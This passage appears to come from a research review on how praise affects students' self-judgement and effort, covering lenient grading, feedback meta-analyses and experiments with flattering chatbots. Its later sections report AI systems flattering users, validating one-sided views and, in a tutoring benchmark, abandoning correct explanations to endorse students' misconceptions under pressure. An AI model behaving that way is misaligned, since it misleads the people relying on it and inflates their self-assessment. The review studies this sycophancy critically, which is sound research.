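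This experiment is unusually close to machine praise because the children thought a machine had measured their ability. It suggests that such praise can change self-assessment without changing performance, at least within one session. But with about 32 children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of around d = 0.7. Every group received feedback, so praise and criticism could also have had the same effect on recall. The children also had little chance to act on their new confidence, for instance by choosing harder work or giving up revision.

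Forsyth, Lawrence and colleagues report in *Attempting to Improve the Academic Performance of Struggling College Students* that one attempt to help struggling college students by bolstering their self-worth backfired.

A high opinion of oneself may also be easier to lose when it depends on someone else's praise. Robins and Beer's self-enhancers could dismiss their teammates' rankings because they trusted their own judgement. A student who thinks well of their essays only because a chatbot praised them has less reason to dismiss a teacher's C, and might correct the mistake sooner. But they could also show the chatbot the marked essay and ask whether the grade was fair. If it replied that the grade was unfair, the student could go on overrating their essays for as long as they kept asking.

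## Lenient grades and other inflated feedback in schools

Lenient grading is the closest parallel to years of machine praise for which researchers have long-term data. A lenient teacher tells students for a school year that their work is better than it is, and researchers can look up those students' later test scores, degrees and wages. Research on feedback and self-esteem messages adds evidence about encouragement that doesn't count towards a grade.

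### Isolating a teacher's leniency

Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A’s, Less Pay*, studied 868,217 high-school students in Los Angeles between 2004 and 2013, and students at Maryland's public high schools between 2013 and 2023. Only the Maryland records continue into college and employment.

High grades can come from easy marking, good teaching or able students. To separate these, the researchers predicted each student's grade in maths or English from other information:

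Grade = β₁ × this year's test score + β₂ × last year's grade + other past results + teacher's leniency + error

The test is standardised, and the other past results include earlier test scores, absences and suspensions. Suppose the equation predicts that two similar classes will average 2.5 on the four-point grade scale, halfway between a C and a B. If one teacher's class averages 2.8 and the other's averages 2.3, the first teacher's leniency is +0.3 and the second's is −0.2. Denning and colleagues estimated each teacher's leniency in a given year from the teacher's classes in other years, so that one unusual class wouldn't distort the estimate.

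Lenient teachers' students did worse the following year, which counts against the possibility that these teachers looked lenient only because they taught something valuable that the tests missed, such as how to work in groups. Schools did not assign students to teachers at random, so unmeasured differences between students may remain. The researchers checked several differences they had left out of the equation, including results from two years earlier and, in Maryland, race and family income. These made almost no difference to the leniency scores.

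Denning and colleagues distinguish general leniency, which raises grades on average, from leniency at the pass mark, which turns an F into a D. The change from F to D matters because students who fail must retake the class to earn credit. Many teachers are lenient in both ways. The two measures correlated at 0.86 in Los Angeles and at about 0.35 in Maryland, where hardly anyone fails.

### Test scores, graduation and earnings

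The table shows the estimated effects of one year with maths and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient than average. The estimates in each column control for the other kind of leniency and for how much the teachers usually improved students' test scores and behaviour.

| Outcome | General leniency | Leniency at the pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next year's test scores, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations in maths, −0.021 in English | No effect |
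| Graduating from high school within five years | −0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles, −0.1 in Maryland | +0.5 in Los Angeles (p < .1), +0.2 in Maryland |
| Taking the SAT, a college entrance test | −0.5 points in both places | No effect |
| Enrolling in college within a year, Maryland | −0.6 points | No effect |
| Yearly earnings in the first six years, Maryland | $56 to $145 lower | Slightly higher for three years, then unclear |

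General leniency slightly worsened most of these outcomes. A drop of 0.024 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 49th, and the effect on test scores in Maryland was even smaller. Weaker and stronger students' scores fell by similar amounts.

Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher one standard deviation more lenient than average costs their students a total of $213,872 in lifetime earnings for each year of teaching, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. This assumes that the earnings loss of about 0.9% in the first six years lasts for the students' whole careers. By the seventh year the sample had shrunk by about 70%, so most of the $213,872 is an extrapolation.

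Leniency at the pass mark had more mixed effects. It made students less likely to repeat a year, by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, and mainly helped weaker students graduate. However, it moved some Maryland students from four-year to two-year colleges and reduced the number who earned bachelor's degrees.

Few teachers are lenient in only one of these ways. In Los Angeles, a teacher one standard deviation above average in general leniency would typically be 0.86 standard deviations above average in leniency at the pass mark. Together, the two would lower graduation by about 0.4 points (−0.8 + 0.86 × 0.5). This overlap also makes it hard to tell exactly how much each contributes.

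The estimates also describe a single year of easy grades, because having a lenient teacher one year barely predicted having one the next (the correlation was 0.14 in Los Angeles and practically zero in Maryland). Several years of easy grades might do more harm, or students might learn to discount them.

### Other research on strict and lenient teachers

Earlier researchers also found that strict grading raises test scores. *Do High Grading Standards Affect Student Performance?* (Figlio and Lucas, 2000) compared each child's progress under stricter and more lenient teachers, using four years of data on every third, fourth and fifth grader in a large school district. High achievers seemed to gain most from strict grading in low-achieving classes, and low achievers in high-achieving classes.

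Gershenson and colleagues found the same in North Carolina. They studied 365,004 algebra students and 4,445 teachers, according to EdCentral's *The positive effects of higher grading standards on student math achievement*. LA School Report says that strict grading benefited all 20 student groups the researchers examined, which differed by race, sex, class rank and earlier achievement.

But both teams counted teachers as strict if their students did better on standardised tests than their grades suggested. Such teachers may mark strictly, or they may teach well. When Denning and colleagues recreated the two teams' measures with the Los Angeles data, they found a correlation of 0.76 with how much teachers raised test scores, and a slightly weaker one (−0.67) with their own measure of general leniency. Some of the apparent benefit of strict grading may therefore come from good teaching.

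Two studies that Denning and colleagues cite avoid much of this problem. Insler and colleagues (2021) used data from the US Naval Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. Students whose instructors gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses. Bowden and colleagues (2023) studied a change in North Carolina's grading policy and found that more generous grades reduced attendance and college-entrance test scores for some students.

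The evidence on graduation and careers is less consistent. Betts and Grogger, in *The Impact of Grading Standards on Student Achievement*, found that higher standards raised test scores, especially among the strongest students, but did not help students get further in education and reduced high-school graduation among Black and Hispanic students. Graduation may have fallen because stricter schools fail more students, which would fit Denning and colleagues' results for the pass mark. Mozenter (2019) found that lenient grading in middle school had no long-term effects. There is therefore fairly good evidence that lenient grading slightly reduces learning, but the case that it reduces earnings depends mostly on the Maryland data.

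### Why grades are an imperfect model of chatbot praise

Colleges and employers can see a student's grades, and Landaud and colleagues (2024) found that students who got higher grades by chance benefited in the long term. An undeserved A may therefore help a student's career even if the student learns less. A chatbot's praise for a mediocre essay doesn't have this benefit, because colleges and employers don't see the praise.

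Lenient grades also let students reach their goals with less work. A student who wants an A can stop studying earlier if the teacher gives As for B-quality work, and may know that the teacher is an easy marker. Denning and colleagues attribute the harm of general leniency mainly to this drop in effort, and they found that lenient teachers' students were absent more often. They did not measure how students judged their own work, so their results don't show that easy grades make students overconfident.

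Praise from a chatbot doesn't earn a student anything, but it could still persuade them to stop working on an assignment early. A student who hands in a first draft because the chatbot called it insightful loses the practice of rewriting it. Unlike the student with the easy teacher, they have also misjudged their work.

Finally, students have to take a teacher's grade seriously because the teacher has authority over them. They can ignore a chatbot or ask a different one, so its praise should influence them less. But a chatbot can comment on every draft in every subject for years, whereas students in Los Angeles and Maryland usually had a different teacher the next year.

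### When feedback lowers performance

Feedback experiments avoid some of these problems because many of them test comments or scores that don't count towards a qualification. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 comparisons between people who had received feedback and people who had not. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of the comparisons. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain these harmful effects.

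In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi explain the negative results by where feedback directs people's attention. In their theory, people improve when they notice a gap between their performance and a goal and try to close it, but they can attend to only a few things at once. A comment about a weak second paragraph directs a student's attention to the essay, while "You're a gifted writer" directs it to the student, who may start to wonder whether they really are gifted. Such thoughts leave less attention for the essay and can also cause distracting emotions.

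Both praise and destructive criticism directed at the person should distract people in this way, and Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback improved performance less when it contained either one. They thought the distraction would matter most on complex tasks, and might even help on simple ones. Writing an essay is complex, particularly for a weak writer. However, they compared different experiments, and those that included praise may have differed in other ways too. They also focused on motivation and performance, and largely left aside what people learn from feedback.

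Praise might also hide the gap between a student's performance and the goal. In *The Future of Feedback*, a report on a workshop of 50 researchers, Meyer, Köller and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on praise mixed. They note that praise can reduce engagement when it implies that a student has already reached the goal. A student who hears that a mediocre essay is excellent has no obvious reason to revise it.

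### Information and bare praise

More recent evidence suggests that students benefit mainly from the information in feedback. In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.48 after they removed extreme values, and 17% of the effects were negative, a much lower share than Kluger and DeNisi found. The difference may be partly because about a quarter of the comparisons were between the same students before and after feedback, and students often improve even without feedback.

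| Type of feedback | What students receive | Average effect (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards or punishments | Pleasant or unpleasant consequences, with very little information | 0.24 |
| Corrective | Whether the work is right and what the correct answer is | 0.46 |
| High-information | Corrective feedback plus help with managing their own attention, emotions or motivation | 0.99 |

Wisniewski and colleagues had no separate category for praise. "Great essay!" would presumably belong in the first row, but so would prizes and punishments, so 0.24 is not an estimate for praise alone. About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of the feedback behind those negative effects consisted of uninformative rewards or punishments.

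All these averages are probably too high, because studies in journals reported larger effects than dissertations did (0.49 against 0.36). The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, although the first and last rows contain only about 40 comparisons each. If the ranking is right, praise may do little harm when it comes with specific advice on what to fix. A chatbot that only compliments an essay would deprive the student of the benefit of that advice.

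### Self-esteem messages for struggling students

Forsyth and colleagues tried to bolster struggling students' self-worth. They recruited 90 students who had scored below 80% on the first exam in a large psychology course, and 86 finished the study. All the students received a review question by email every week for six weeks. One randomly chosen group also received messages encouraging high self-esteem, such as "Hold your head—and your self-esteem—high." Another group received messages urging them to take responsibility for their grades, and a third received only the review questions.

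Among students with a D or F on the first exam, those who received the self-esteem messages fell from 57% to 38% on the final exam, while scores in the other two groups did not change. Forsyth and colleagues had expected both kinds of message to help. They suggest that the self-esteem messages may have taught weak students to feel good about themselves whatever their grades, so that the students studied less, but the researchers did not measure studying.

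The result is striking but fragile. Only 45 of the original students had a D or F, about 15 in each group, and the key interaction only just reached significance (p = .05). The messages also may not have raised self-esteem. Students who received them averaged 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.9 for those who received only review questions, but the difference was not significant. Seventeen students didn't answer the self-esteem questions.

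No direct replication is known. Forsyth and colleagues wrote that they could not ethically justify one without removing the risk to students' grades. The messages were also closer to what a chatbot might say to comfort a student after a bad grade than to typical machine praise, because they did not praise the students' work.

### Criticism with high standards

Teachers who worry about discouraging students often put praise before criticism, as chatbots do. Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) tested this in *The mentor's dilemma*, where a White reviewer gave Black and White undergraduates mostly negative feedback on their essays. Some students received only the criticism, and others also received general praise. For a third group, the reviewer explained that the criticism reflected high standards and that the student could meet them. Researchers call this approach wise feedback.

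Wise feedback made Black students more motivated and less inclined to suspect the reviewer of bias. They responded no better to criticism with praise than to criticism alone. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) summarise these results in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* and explain that students may take generous praise as a sign of low expectations. In further experiments, mentioning high standards without assuring Black students that they could meet them did not help, and neither did simply telling them that they could do better.

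Yeager and colleagues then tested wise feedback in schools. In one experiment, seventh graders who received it with their teacher's criticism were more likely to revise an essay. In a second, students who received it wrote better final drafts. The effects were generally stronger for African American students, especially those who distrusted their school. In a third experiment, the researchers taught students at a low-income high school to interpret criticism as a sign of high standards and belief in their potential, and African American students' grades rose.

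Yeager and colleagues later reported that a single handwritten note had effects lasting years. According to the Society for Research in Child Development, they had randomly assigned some of 88 seventh graders to receive the note with their teacher's comments. The University of Texas at Austin reports that African American students who received it had fewer discipline incidents the next year and were more likely to enrol in college over five years later. The researchers think trust builds on itself, since a student who trusts a teacher uses the criticism, improves and then has more reason to trust. But 88 students is a very small sample for estimating an effect on college enrolment, especially when only some of them were African American.

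Other researchers have rarely tried to repeat these results. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) describes itself as the first conceptual replication, a test of the same idea in a new setting. It randomly assigned 94 undergraduates to receive a wise-feedback message or not, and concluded that strong relationships are central to how students respond to feedback. With about 47 students per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around d = 0.6 or more. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) describes an online course, still in development, that trains teachers to give wise feedback. The researchers have tested it with 36 teachers but have not yet measured whether it helps students.

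A developer could easily instruct a chatbot to add an assurance like this to its criticism. The school experiments assigned the assurance at random, regardless of the quality of students' work, but it came from a teacher who knew them and would read their next draft. Students might find it less convincing from a chatbot, particularly if they noticed that it told everyone the same thing.

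## Single-session experiments with flattering computers and chatbots

People may take praise from a machine less seriously than praise from a parent or teacher. Researchers have tested this since the 1990s, first with simple desktop programs and recently with chatbots. The newer experiments are much larger and suggest that a single conversation can change how people see themselves, at least for a few minutes. But few of them test praise by itself, and their results depend heavily on what the flattering chatbot is compared with.

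### Whether praise from a machine counts

In the 1990s, the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings. For example, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had earlier helped them than to a different computer.

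In the same year, Fogg and Nass, in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery on 41 people working on a task with a computer. They told one group that the computer's praise was a real evaluation, and another that it had nothing to do with the quality of their work. A third group got generic feedback. Compared with the third group, people in the second group were in a better mood, thought they had done better and liked the computer more. They responded much like the people who believed the praise was real.

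If this result applies to chatbots, a warning that the chatbot praises everyone would not fully protect the student with the three essays. But with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, around d = 1.1 or larger.

Later attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success. In 2004, Johnson, Gardner and Wiles ran a similar flattery experiment with 158 Australian students, and only those with a lot of computer experience responded to the flattery. This does not fit the expectation that people stop responding as they get used to computers. In 2023, Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the founding experiments of the field, in which people had rated a computer more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating. Heyselaar did not find the effect, and suggested that people may respond socially only to new kinds of technology. That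 experiment tested politeness rather than flattery, and used desktop computers rather than chatbots, which hold conversations and may seem more like people.

A more recent experiment was more like using a modern chatbot. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) gave 27 computer science students two tutoring sessions by text chat. They told the students that one tutor was human and the other was an AI, but the same person typed in both sessions, following a script with praise such as "Nice work, you did that without help!"

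The label made no difference to how competent the students felt, with a median score of 10 out of 12 for both tutors. They felt closer to the "human" tutor (19 versus 16 out of 24), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, 11 students doubted that an AI could really care about them. Some found its friendliness artificial, but another said its compliments had made them feel they could succeed, even though they had lacked confidence at first.

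This suggests that students can find an AI's praise useful without finding it sincere. Henderlong and Lepper's view that praise must seem sincere before anything else matters may therefore not apply well to chatbots. A student might ignore the warmth of "nice thinking" and still take it to mean they are on the right track.

The study can't isolate the effect of praise, because both tutors gave it. The praise was also mostly deserved, since it usually followed a correct answer. Several students thought the "human" tutor sounded like an AI, which may have hidden some of the effect of the label. With only 27 students, Vu and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference.

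In two older experiments, Lipnevich and Smith gave students detailed feedback on their essays and said it came from either an instructor or a computer. The label made little difference to the students' performance. But in the follow-up study, some students who thought a computer had written the feedback dismissed its praise because they assumed it was programmed to say the same nice things to everybody. This is some of the most direct evidence that people discount machine praise. Students may find it harder to discount praise from a modern chatbot that mentions details of their essay.

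### Chatbots that flatter or challenge political views

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments on self-ratings, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The three experiments had 3,285 participants in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments worked.

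In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned them to one of four groups:

- A sycophantic chatbot, with instructions to validate their views on gun control.
- A disagreeable chatbot, with instructions to question those views and introduce other perspectives.
- An unprompted chatbot, which discussed gun control without any special instructions.
- A control chatbot, which talked about owning dogs and cats.

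The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

Sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to consider themselves better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. The conversations were about politics, and people had not shown the chatbot an essay or taken a test. Having their opinions validated seems to have raised their opinion of themselves. If so, a chatbot could inflate a student's view of their intelligence without praising it.

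People already rate themselves well above average without chatbots, so this probably made most people's self-assessments less accurate. But without test scores to compare the ratings with, nobody can tell whose.

Iyer (2025) reports fairly small effects on political attitudes in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The sycophantic chatbot also raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The unprompted chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, though the researchers had expected it to. A model instructed to flatter can therefore have effects that its ordinary version lacks.

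The gap between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots was nearly 5 points, but almost half of it came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate. Without the control group, readers might have attributed the whole gap to sycophancy.

The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots support or challenge people with facts and others simply validate or disagree with them. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots used facts. One-sided facts were also the main reason people became more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation.

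This result doesn't show that compliments are pleasant but harmless. In a debate about gun control, "great point" contains no information about guns, but when a student asks how good their essay is, "this is insightful" is an answer, though a vague one. Because praise for work is partly validation and partly information, the result doesn't show how it would affect a student's judgement of an essay. It also doesn't show whether facts or validation raised people's ratings of their own intelligence.

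People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, which would make it hard for users to discount the flattery.

### Feeling in the right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on arguments between people, with 2,405 participants. In each of the first two, about 800 people imagined being in a dispute in which most Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

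| Experiment | Increase in feeling "in the right" (1–7 scale) | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship (1–7 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the labelled source | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 | 0.49 |

Each figure is the difference between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. But a one-point difference on a seven-point scale is still large after one conversation. In messages to the other person, 75% of people who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones.

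In the tone and live-chat experiments, people trusted the sycophantic replies 6–9% more and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. This matters for habitual praise because people who like a flattering chatbot will probably hear more from it. However, the researchers only asked people whether they would return and did not track whether they did.

Cheng and colleagues also tested two possible safeguards. In the first experiment, they wrote the replies in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. In the second, they told people that the reply came from either a person or an AI. Neither change significantly altered how much the sycophantic replies affected people's judgement, although people trusted a reply less and considered it lower in quality when they thought an AI had written it. Similarly, people in *Silicon sycophants* knew the praise was arbitrary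 and still thought they had done better.

Estimates of such differences are less precise than estimates of the main effect, so a modest benefit from a neutral tone or an AI label could have gone unnoticed. Still, neither safeguard seems likely to solve the problem.

These experiments had no neutral group. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The figures in the table therefore combine the effects of approval and criticism, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, the two contributed about equally, but that result was for political attitudes.

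The experiments also measured whether people felt morally right, not whether they overrated their abilities. The closest parallel is a student who shows the chatbot an essay that got a C and asks whether the teacher was unfair. If the chatbot takes the student's side, the student might become surer that the essay deserved a better grade and less willing to revise it. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they were one-sided, much like the replies of the political chatbots that gave only supporting facts.

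### How users rate flattering answers

Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to critical ones, but this doesn't mean that people want as much flattery as possible. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one instructed to be strongly sycophantic, and a default version with no such instructions.

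In one experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week. They rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default chatbot. But they did not rate either sycophantic chatbot significantly higher than the default one.

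The default chatbot was already fairly sycophantic, so adding more flattery may have made no difference. It is also unclear from the ratings whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. A chatbot that criticised more tactfully might have been rated higher.

In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one about the wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from a chatbot at least twice and then revised each email. This resembles the situation of the student with the essays, except that the researchers told the chatbots not to rewrite the text. Another AI model marked the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which chatbot had given the feedback.

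| Chatbot | Accuracy after repeated challenges, in a separate test | Discussions after which confidence fell | Average words added to an email | Average gain in email score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 13.9% | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 3.6% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 8.8 | 0.24 |

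The chatbots differed greatly in accuracy, but the final emails were about equally good. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, the accuracy-first group's emails scored 0.03 points higher than the default group's (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18), so a large difference in quality is unlikely. The result is weaker evidence about essays, since many adults can write a decent complaint email without much help.

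People added more text after feedback from the accuracy-first chatbot, and the difference from the mildly sycophantic chatbot was significant. This fits the idea that flattery leads people to stop revising sooner. But the strongly sycophantic group added about as much as the default group, so more flattery did not consistently mean less work.

The results for confidence are also hard to interpret. People's confidence in their opinions about public policy rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between chatbots. It fell more often after talking to the accuracy-first chatbot than the default one, but it also fell fairly often after talking to the strongly sycophantic one. The researchers did not report how good people thought their emails were, so the experiment does not show whether flattery made them overrate their writing.

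In tests without human participants, Naveed and Fain asked the same chatbots for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without saying "I really like" the piece. Excluding ties, adding the statement made the feedback more positive in 94.7% of comparisons for the default chatbot and 65.2% for the accuracy-first chatbot. A student who mentions being proud of an essay will therefore usually get a warmer reply than one who doesn't. The praise would then partly repeat the student's own opinion while looking like independent confirmation.

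### When a sycophantic chatbot made choices more moderate

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the most important evidence against the fear that flattery pushes people to extremes, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30 that other economists had compiled. In one, people chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Others involved investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill.

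For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, to talk to an ordinary one for a few minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. In the average conversation, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to flatter people in all 30 tasks. Yet it made people's choices more moderate. Without a chatbot, people leaning towards opposite options made choices that differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. After people talked to the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 0.81, roughly a fifth smaller.

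The reduction is 0.13 instead of 0.22 if the researchers use people's certainty rather than their choices in the three tasks with only two options. In those tasks, anything that makes people less predictable tends to narrow the gap. Even the smaller estimate goes against the prediction of 82% of the 249 experts surveyed, who expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. If 62% of the considerations support someone's leaning, the other 38% don't, and the person is more likely to have overlooked those. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without a chatbot.

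The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the moderating effect almost disappeared, so sycophancy did affect people. But even this chatbot did not make their choices more extreme than they were without a chatbot.

People became more certain of their decisions after using either chatbot. The more sycophantic one increased their certainty more but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. This less reassuring result for calibration is what we would expect if flattery makes people overconfident. Similarly, Batista and Griffiths found that their chatbot's confirming examples made people more certain of a wrong rule.

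Of the parts of sycophancy the researchers tested, the share of supporting considerations best predicted the effect on choices, and flattery predicted it worst. Like Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, this suggests that what a chatbot leaves out matters more than how nicely it talks. A chatbot that praises the student's essay and then names its two worst faults may do more good than harm.

People rated the ordinary chatbot slightly higher than the more sycophantic one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, these results suggest that people dislike being contradicted but gain little from extra flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so their findings fit this explanation too.

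The tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, had little to do with people's opinion of themselves, which limits what the experiment can show about praise. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might have stronger effects when someone's ego or identity is at stake, as it often is when people ask a chatbot about their own writing.

They also found that people who used AI at least weekly became more moderate than less frequent users after talking to the ordinary chatbot. This is one of the few clues about habitual users from single-session experiments, and it doesn't suggest that regular use makes people more vulnerable. However, frequent users may have differed from the others before they tried a chatbot.

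### Separating praise from agreement

Few of these experiments other than *Silicon sycophants* tested praise alone. Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot validated people's political views, Cheng and colleagues' approved of their behaviour, and Conlon and Schwardmann's supported their decisions. All three chatbots could compliment users, but they also agreed with them and often gave reasons. If users then rated themselves more highly, the compliments, the agreement or the reasons may have been the cause.

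Researchers can study agreement separately from flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment on self-driving cars by Sun and Wang (2026), in which agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI but left their attitudes largely unchanged. Similar experiments on users' own work would be more informative about machine praise.

An experiment could have 400 students each write an essay and get a chatbot's estimate of its mark. Half would get an accurate estimate and half would get one that is 15 points too high. Within each half, the chatbot would also compliment a random half of the students. All the students would then predict the mark a teacher will give. If the inflated estimates raise these predictions but the compliments don't, developers could keep the compliments and correct the estimates. If compliments raise predictions even when the estimate is accurate, they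 are a problem too. Another group that gets no feedback would show whether accurate estimates help students predict their marks better than they would on their own.

### What one session can show

Randomised single-session experiments have two advantages over the family studies. They can show that a chatbot's reply caused a change in what people think or feel soon afterwards, and they can compare different replies fairly because people are assigned to them at random.

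But some of the change may only reflect a passing mood. People in a good mood tend to judge many things more favourably, including themselves. In *Silicon sycophants*, flattery improved both people's mood and their opinion of their performance, and the better mood could have caused the higher opinion. Repeating the self-ratings a day later would help to show whether the higher opinion lasts after the mood has passed.

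The recent chatbot experiments also provide almost no evidence about resilience, because none of them tested whether flattered people tried again after a bad result. Such a test matters because person praise seemed to harm children only after a failure.

A single session also cannot show whether effects add up. If each daily conversation with a flattering chatbot raised a student's estimate of their marks by 4 points, and three-quarters of the accumulated effect survived until the next day, the estimate would eventually be 16 points too high just after each conversation (4 ÷ (1 − 0.75)). If only a quarter survived, the estimate would never be more than about 5 points too high. If all of it survived, the error would keep growing until something else stopped it. The student may also get used to the flattery, so that the hundredth compliment raises the estimate less than the first.

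The cases all look the same on the first day, so to tell them apart, researchers need to bring the same people back repeatedly, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for three weeks.

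## Learning with AI feedback: self-assessment accuracy, errors and effort

Teachers can mark schoolwork, so researchers can compare how good students think their work is with how good it actually is. Most of the experiments on political views and personal conflicts didn't allow this comparison, because nobody could mark the participants' opinions right or wrong. But a chatbot that comments on schoolwork usually gives help as well as praise, and help alone might change how students judge themselves and how hard they try.

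### Judging an essay before and after feedback

The main evidence that AI feedback can make self-assessment more accurate comes from Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence*. In their study, 459 upper secondary students wrote an argumentative essay in English as a foreign language, assessed their own performance, revised the essay and assessed themselves again. One randomly chosen group received feedback on the first draft from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and the other revised without feedback.

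On average, the feedback made no significant difference to the accuracy of students' self-assessments. An experiment this size would probably have detected a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a large overall benefit or harm is unlikely. However, students who had misjudged their first drafts improved more with feedback than similar students without it.

Extreme errors tend to shrink on their own, as in the research on overconfident children, but this would happen in both groups, so it can't explain why the students with feedback improved more.

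In exploratory analyses, students who had judged their first drafts accurately became less accurate after feedback. This may be regression to the mean, since a student who guesses their mark exactly has probably been a little lucky. The decline would be evidence of harm only if similar students without feedback declined less. The feedback may also have led students to change their essays more, leaving them with a less familiar text to judge.

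Liebenow and colleagues tested feedback as a whole, not praise. Their result suggests that students who overrate their essays could benefit from a chatbot's comments, at least over one revision. It doesn't show whether praise would increase or reduce this benefit.

### Tutors that withdraw a correction

A chatbot that drops its criticism as soon as a student objects is unlikely to correct the student's overestimate. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that students need "corrective friction", in which a tutor exposes their misconceptions and challenges them supportively. They consider it a safety problem when a tutor endorses a false belief under pressure, because students tend to trust tutors and often can't check the answers.

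To measure this, Kasneci and Kasneci used language models to write and check 360 misconceptions in six subjects, each with a correct explanation and a plausible defence. In each test, a simulated student states the misconception, the chatbot replies, the student pushes back, and the chatbot gives a second reply, which is the only one that counts. They varied how confidently the student spoke and what kind of pressure the student applied.

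| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced terms from the wrong context, such as relativity in a basic physics problem | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority ("my notes say I'm right") | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong") | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Overall, the models gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. If a student defended 20 misconceptions over a year, a chatbot that gave way at that rate would endorse about three of them, and the chance of it endorsing at least one would be about 95%. Real failures cluster around particular misconceptions, so some students would encounter several and others none.

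The 14.1% depends heavily on who judges the replies. Kasneci and Kasneci used the same two models as judges, and GPT-5.2 did not classify any of its own replies as sycophantic. The researchers settled the 530 disagreements themselves and judged 520 of those replies sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed, and judged 10 of them sycophantic. If that share held for all such replies, the overall rate would be about 23%. Other people might be more lenient, since a kind correction can look very similar to a polite retreat.

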